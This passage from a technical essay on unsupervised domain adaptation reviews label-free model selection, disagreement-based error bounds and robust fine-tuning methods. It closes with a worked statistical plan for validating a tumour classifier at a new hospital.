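Musgrave and colleagues tested such scores on a million saved models. They trained ten UDA algorithms with 100 random settings each on 31 source-target pairs and saved each run at 20 points. For each algorithm, they identified the score that best tracked true target accuracy.

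The best score for DANN was accuracy on held-out source data. For MCC, which has no alignment penalty, it was a clustering score that measures how well groups of images with similar features match the predicted classes. The table shows each method's gain over source-only training in percentage points, averaged from the published results for each pair. DomainNet126 is a reduced version of DomainNet with 126 classes and four styles.

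| Data | DANN, chosen with target labels | DANN, chosen without | MCC, chosen with target labels | MCC, chosen without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Office-Home | 5.1 | 0.4 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| DomainNet126 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 10.6 |

Almost all of DANN's gain disappeared when models were selected without target labels. On DomainNet126, this happened because every run started from a source-only model, which had higher source accuracy than the adapted models. Selecting by source accuracy avoided bad adapted models but also rejected good ones. On the digits with random backgrounds, it reduced the gain from 34.6 points to zero.

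MCC kept most of its gain on two of the three benchmarks. However, the team used target labels to choose the score for each algorithm, so even the label-free results are a little optimistic for someone with a new dataset.

*SKADA-Bench* covers text, tables and brain signals as well as images. Its main tests compared 20 "shallow" methods, which adapt fixed features or train a simple classifier on them. The correlation between validation score and target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation and 0.56 for importance weighting, but at most 0.06 for entropy and deep embedded validation. Even with the first two, a score close to 1 could go with a true accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. These correlations pool different datasets, so they partly measure how well a score separates easy datasets from hard ones, which a developer doesn't need. The accuracy of the selected models is more relevant,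 and for some methods it was up to 10% lower than with selection using target labels.

The benchmark also includes Deep CORAL and DANN. The table gives target accuracy in per cent. The choices made without labels used MixVal, which mixes pairs of target images and checks whether the model's predictions stay consistent.

| Data | Source-only | CORAL, label-free | CORAL, target labels | DANN, label-free | DANN, target labels |
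|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS digits | 85 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 90 |
| Office-31 | 77 | 77 | 82 | 79 | 76 |
| Office-Home | 58 | 59 | 63 | 59 | 60 |
| Brain signals | 54 | 54 | 54 | 41 | 42 |

On the two office datasets, choosing settings without target labels lowered CORAL's score by 4 to 5 points, nearly its whole gain. These results are noisy because each comes from a single split of the data. DANN, for example, scored higher on Office-31 without target labels than with them. On brain signals, DANN lost 12 to 13 points however its settings were chosen, so better selection among the settings tried would not have helped.

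Results on medical images are similar. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained ten algorithms on seven transfers between brain-scan or chest X-ray datasets. Choosing among the trained models with target labels gave a balanced accuracy of 90.8%. The best single label-free score, the normalised version of deep embedded validation, gave 81.5%, and information maximisation gave 79.8%.

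The team's own method reached 84.5%. Within each algorithm, it uses each of several scores to pick a candidate model, averages the candidates' predictions, and selects the model that agrees most with that average. This recovers about a third of the loss, but it can't detect an error that most of the candidates share. The published comparison also has no source-only baseline, so a hospital can't tell from it whether any selected model was better than one trained without adaptation.

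### Estimating error from disagreement

A developer who has already picked a model may want to know how high its target error could be. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) estimates this by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source images and disagree with it as much as possible on target images. If the critic can't disagree with the model much on the target, the true labels probably don't either, which would mean the model's target error is low.

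Let $\Delta$ be the critic's rate of disagreement with the model on the target minus its rate on the source. If the true labels differ from the model's predictions by no more than this, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T\le \hat R_S+\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}$$

where $\hat R_S$ is the error on $n_S$ held-out source images and $n_T$ is the number of target images. Suppose the source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of source patches and 21% of target patches, so $\Delta$ is 0.18. With 5,000 patches from each hospital and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is 0.048. The error is then at most about 28%, so accuracy is at least 72%.

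Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, including VisDA, DomainNet, FMoW and Camelyon17. They tried one version with a critic that used all of the model's features and another with a critic that used only its final class scores. The second version gives a tighter bound.

| Training | Critic's input | Bound held | Average gap between bound and true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM and other non-adversarial methods | Class scores | 98.9% | 15.0 points |
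| ERM and other non-adversarial methods | All features | 100% | 28.1 points |
| DANN and CDAN (CDANN) | Class scores | 75.0% | 9.4 points |
| DANN and CDAN (CDANN) | All features | 100% | 19.2 points |

The tighter version failed for a quarter of the models trained with DANN or CDAN, as Rosenfeld and Garg expected. A critic that disagrees with the model mostly on target images can serve as a domain classifier that guesses "target" when the two disagree and "source" otherwise. With equal numbers of source and target images, this classifier is right with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$, or 59% in the example. DANN trains its features to make domain classifiers fail, so it also pushes $\Delta$ down, whether or not the predictions improve.

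The bound can therefore make an aligned model look better than an equally accurate ERM model, so it shouldn't be used to choose between them. The version that uses all the features can provide a rough worst case. It held for every aligned model, but would typically guarantee only about 66% accuracy for a model with 85% accuracy. Four competing estimators were less reliable as safe limits, overestimating accuracy in 70% to 88% of the tests with non-adversarial training and even more often with DANN and CDAN.

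### Fine-tuning without damaging the backbone

Much of the recent evidence for alignment comes from cases where ordinary fine-tuning had made a pretrained network worse. Several methods prevent that damage directly and need no target data, so a developer can evaluate them by holding out one source hospital at a time.

Linear probing before fine-tuning is the simplest strategy. The developer first freezes the backbone and trains only the last layer, then fine-tunes the whole model. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explain why the order matters in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Fine-tuning changes the features found in source images but not those found only in target images. A last layer fitted to the changed features is then poorly matched to the unchanged ones.

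The effect appears in a tiny network that multiplies its input by a feature weight and then by a last-layer weight, where the right overall factor is 2. Source and target inputs have separate feature weights, both 1 after pre-training, and share the last layer. If the last-layer weight starts at 0 and small gradient steps train it together with the source feature weight, the last-layer weight ends up at about 1.25 and the source feature weight at about 1.60, which gives a product of 2. The target feature weight is still 1, so the factor for target inputs is about 1.25 instead of 2. If linear probing comes first, it sets the last-layer weight to 2, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the factor is right for both source and target inputs.

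Across ten distribution shifts, including FMoW, Kumar's team found that full fine-tuning was on average 2 percentage points more accurate than linear probing on familiar data but 7 points less accurate on shifted data. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning beat full fine-tuning by 1 point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data.

WiSE-FT averages the weights of an image-text model before and after fine-tuning. If a weight is 0.2 in zero-shot CLIP and 0.6 after fine-tuning, an equal mix sets it to 0.4. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports gains over earlier methods of 4 to 6 points on five shifted versions of ImageNet and 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. On six other shifts, including FMoW and iWildCam, the gains ranged from 2 to 23 points. The mixing proportion can be tuned, but an equal mix usually performed nearly as well as the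 best one.

FLYP, from *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), fine-tunes CLIP with its original contrastive loss. It turns each source label into a caption, such as "a photo of a zebra", and trains both the image and text encoders to match images with these captions. On iWildCam, it reached a macro F1 of about 46 on new cameras, 2.7 points above the previous best on the WILDS leaderboard. Averaged over seven shifts, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 4.2 points and linear probing followed by fine-tuning by about 1 point.

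Newer backbones may make fine-tuning unnecessary. On iWildCam, a small classifier that Gardès and colleagues trained on frozen DINOv3 features beat fine-tuning, and it also beat FLYP's score with CLIP by about 5 points.

Adapters are a compromise between freezing and fine-tuning. A small added network computes a correction $a$ to the frozen features $x$, and the classifier uses $x+ra$, rescaled to length 1, where $r$ sets the strength of the correction. The best $r$ is hard to find without a large validation set. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, reduces this problem by training several adapters with random settings and averaging their outputs. The average was more accurate and more robust than the individual adapters and less sensitive to $r$. The adapters can also be merged into one, so the method doesn't require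 running several networks. It is designed for 2 to 16 labelled images per class.

### Refitting the last layer

A developer who has some target labels can keep the features and retrain only the last layer. In *Domain-Adjusted Regression or: ERM May Already Learn Features Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) argue that ERM's features are often good enough for the target and that the main weakness is the classifier fitted to them. If so, a small amount of target data should be enough to fix the classifier.

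Johansson's team found support for this when they fitted a new classifier to DANN's frozen features, but they used plenty of target labels. A two-class last layer on 768 features has 769 parameters, and 200 labels are too few to determine them all. The developer should therefore start from the source-trained layer and penalise large changes to it, or adjust only the decision threshold if labels are very scarce.

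Refitting also uses up labels that could have been used to measure accuracy. Someone with 200 labels might fit on 100 and test on the other 100, or split them into five parts and test on each part in turn after fitting on the other four.

### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

Suppose a team has labelled slides from three hospitals and wants to use its tumour classifier at a fourth. The new hospital can supply thousands of unlabelled slides and a few days of a pathologist's time.

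The team should start by choosing a backbone, because performance differed far more between pathology models than it changed when their features were corrected with ComBat, and the correction lowered performance slightly on average. For each of several backbones, the team can train a simple classifier on data from two hospitals, test it on the third, and repeat until each hospital has been the test set. The best candidates do well in every rotation, and especially in their worst one.

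The team then builds a strong ERM model on the best one or two backbones, with colour augmentation and linear probing before any fine-tuning. It should also keep the frozen backbone with a small classifier in the comparison. If the source hospitals have different mixes of tumour and normal patches, the team should balance the mix across hospitals so that the model can't use the stain as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

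Next, the team trains the candidates that use the new hospital's unlabelled slides. These should include SwAV pre-training and Noisy Student, which both did better than alignment on Camelyon17. For a candidate that uses alignment, the team should sample patches at random from both the training data and the new hospital's slides to keep the class proportions similar, though this approach is untested. The team probably doesn't need every slide, because the benefit of extra unlabelled images levelled off early in Kalluri's experiments.

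While those models train, the pathologist labels one tumour patch and one normal patch from each of 100 patients. A computer should pick the positions at random within each tissue type, because people tend to choose clear examples. It should not use a candidate's predictions to pick them, since this could favour that candidate. Using many patients helps because a model tends to get patches from the same slide right or wrong together. If the 200 patches came from only 10 slides, with a correlation of 0.1 between patches on the same slide, they would carry about as much information as 69 independent ones.

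If a model gets 85% of the 200 patches right, the 95% interval is

$$0.85\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{200}}=0.85\pm0.049$$

or about 80% to 90%. This is enough to notice that a model has fallen to 70%. It is much less informative about tumours alone. If the model finds 80 of the 100 tumour patches, the interval for that rate is about 72% to 88%.

Tumour patches make up half the sample but a smaller share of the hospital's tissue. A model that finds 80% of tumours and mislabels 10% of normal patches would produce 40 correct detections and 95 false alarms on 1,000 random patches, if 50 of them contained tumour. The team will probably need a stricter threshold before anyone uses the model.

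### Which differences 200 labels can settle

Both models should be tested on the same patches, because the comparison then depends only on patches that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the aligned model alone is right on $b$ patches and ERM alone on $c$, the aligned model's lead is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The table shows three possible results on 200 patches.

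| Only the aligned model right | Only ERM right | Lead of the aligned model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 3 points | −2 to 8 |
| 18 | 8 | 5 points | 0 to 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 points | 4 to 16 |

A 10-point lead is convincing and a 5-point lead is borderline, but the sample is too small to tell whether a 3-point lead is real. Many of the gains that papers report for alignment over a strong baseline are this small. If the models disagree on 13% of patches, detecting a 2-point lead takes about 1,250 labels, even if the measured lead equals the true one.

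To compare two models on a two-class task, the team only needs to label the patches on which they disagree. When the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those patches don't affect the difference in accuracy. The team could run both models on 1,500 random patches and label the 195 or so on which they disagree. This gives the same comparison as labelling all 1,500, with a 95% interval of about ±1.8 points. Most of these patches will be normal, so the team should count extra tumours found and extra false alarms separately. The team can tell from these labels which model is better, but not how accurate either one is, so it still needs the original 200.

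With more than two candidates, software can choose the most informative patches to label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces CODA, which starts from the candidates' average predictions and estimates how often each model confuses each pair of classes. It then repeatedly selects the patch whose label should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best. Over 26 selection tasks, CODA found a model within 1 point of the best with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. Most teams would accept that gap. But because CODA doesn't choose patches at random, a model's plain accuracy on the labelled patches is not a fair estimate of its accuracy at the hospital.

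Testing many candidates also inflates the winner's score. If five equally accurate models had independent scores on the 200 patches, the highest score would exceed their true accuracy by about 3 points on average. The models' errors overlap, so the real effect would be smaller, but it is still a reason to check the winner on some new patches.

The team should keep alignment only if it clearly outperforms ERM. If the two tie, ERM is the better choice because it has fewer settings, the disagreement bound is more trustworthy for it, and its results usually vary less between training runs. Because results vary between runs, a good result applies only to the model the team tested, and a model retrained with the same settings must be tested again.

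If no candidate is good enough, labeling more data will probably help more than trying another adaptation method, as it did on FMoW. The team could add the 200 patches to the training data or refit the last layer on them, then have the pathologist label a new test set.

### When nobody can label the target

Some developers can't get target labels. The outcome may take years to appear, privacy rules may keep experts from viewing the images, or a poverty map may cover a country where nobody has run a survey. Strong ERM still works without target labels, but it ignores the unlabeled target data, which is the only information available about the new setting. Alignment is one way to use that data.

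The case for alignment is strongest when the data's appearance changes but each class is about as common in deployment as in training. The clearest example is DANN's gain on the hospital patches in RLSbench, which were balanced on average. A developer who knows from other records that the class mix is similar, and that the difference comes from a new scanner, can reasonably try alignment.

A method with few settings is safer here, since there is no good way to choose them. In *SKADA-Bench*, the original CORAL, which transforms fixed source features to match the target's covariance, averaged at least as high as source-only training on each of the eight real datasets. It gained 14 points on newsgroup posts, 8 on digits and 7 on brain signals, and 1 or less on the other five. CORAL isn't safe against label shift, though. In a simulation where only the class proportions changed, it lowered accuracy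 from 85% to 70%.

The developer can test alignment on the source data. With three labelled hospitals, the developer treats each in turn as the target, hides its labels during training, and then uses them to check whether alignment helped. If alignment fails at any of the three, there is little reason to trust it at a fourth. The test should imitate the real target's class mix, for instance by making 95% of the pretend target's patches normal. Success would still be weak evidence, because three hospitals are few and the new one may differ in other ways.

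Two further checks on the finished model need no labels for individual images. The first compares the share of patches the model labels as tumour with the share estimated from the hospital's records. If the model labels 40% of patches as tumour and the true figure is about 5%, at least 35% of its predictions are wrong. The second compares the aligned model's predictions with those of ERM. If the two disagree on 20% of patches, one of them is wrong on each of those patches, so the worse model has an error rate of at least 10%. Neither check can show that a model is right. For example, a model can predict the correct proportion of tumours but assign them to the wrong patches.

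The remaining risk is that alignment fails without anyone noticing. In a wildlife survey, a biologist may spot implausible counts and correct them later, but a tumour classifier's errors may harm patients before anyone detects them. A team that can't get any target labels for such a classifier therefore has reason to delay deployment or have a pathologist review every result.
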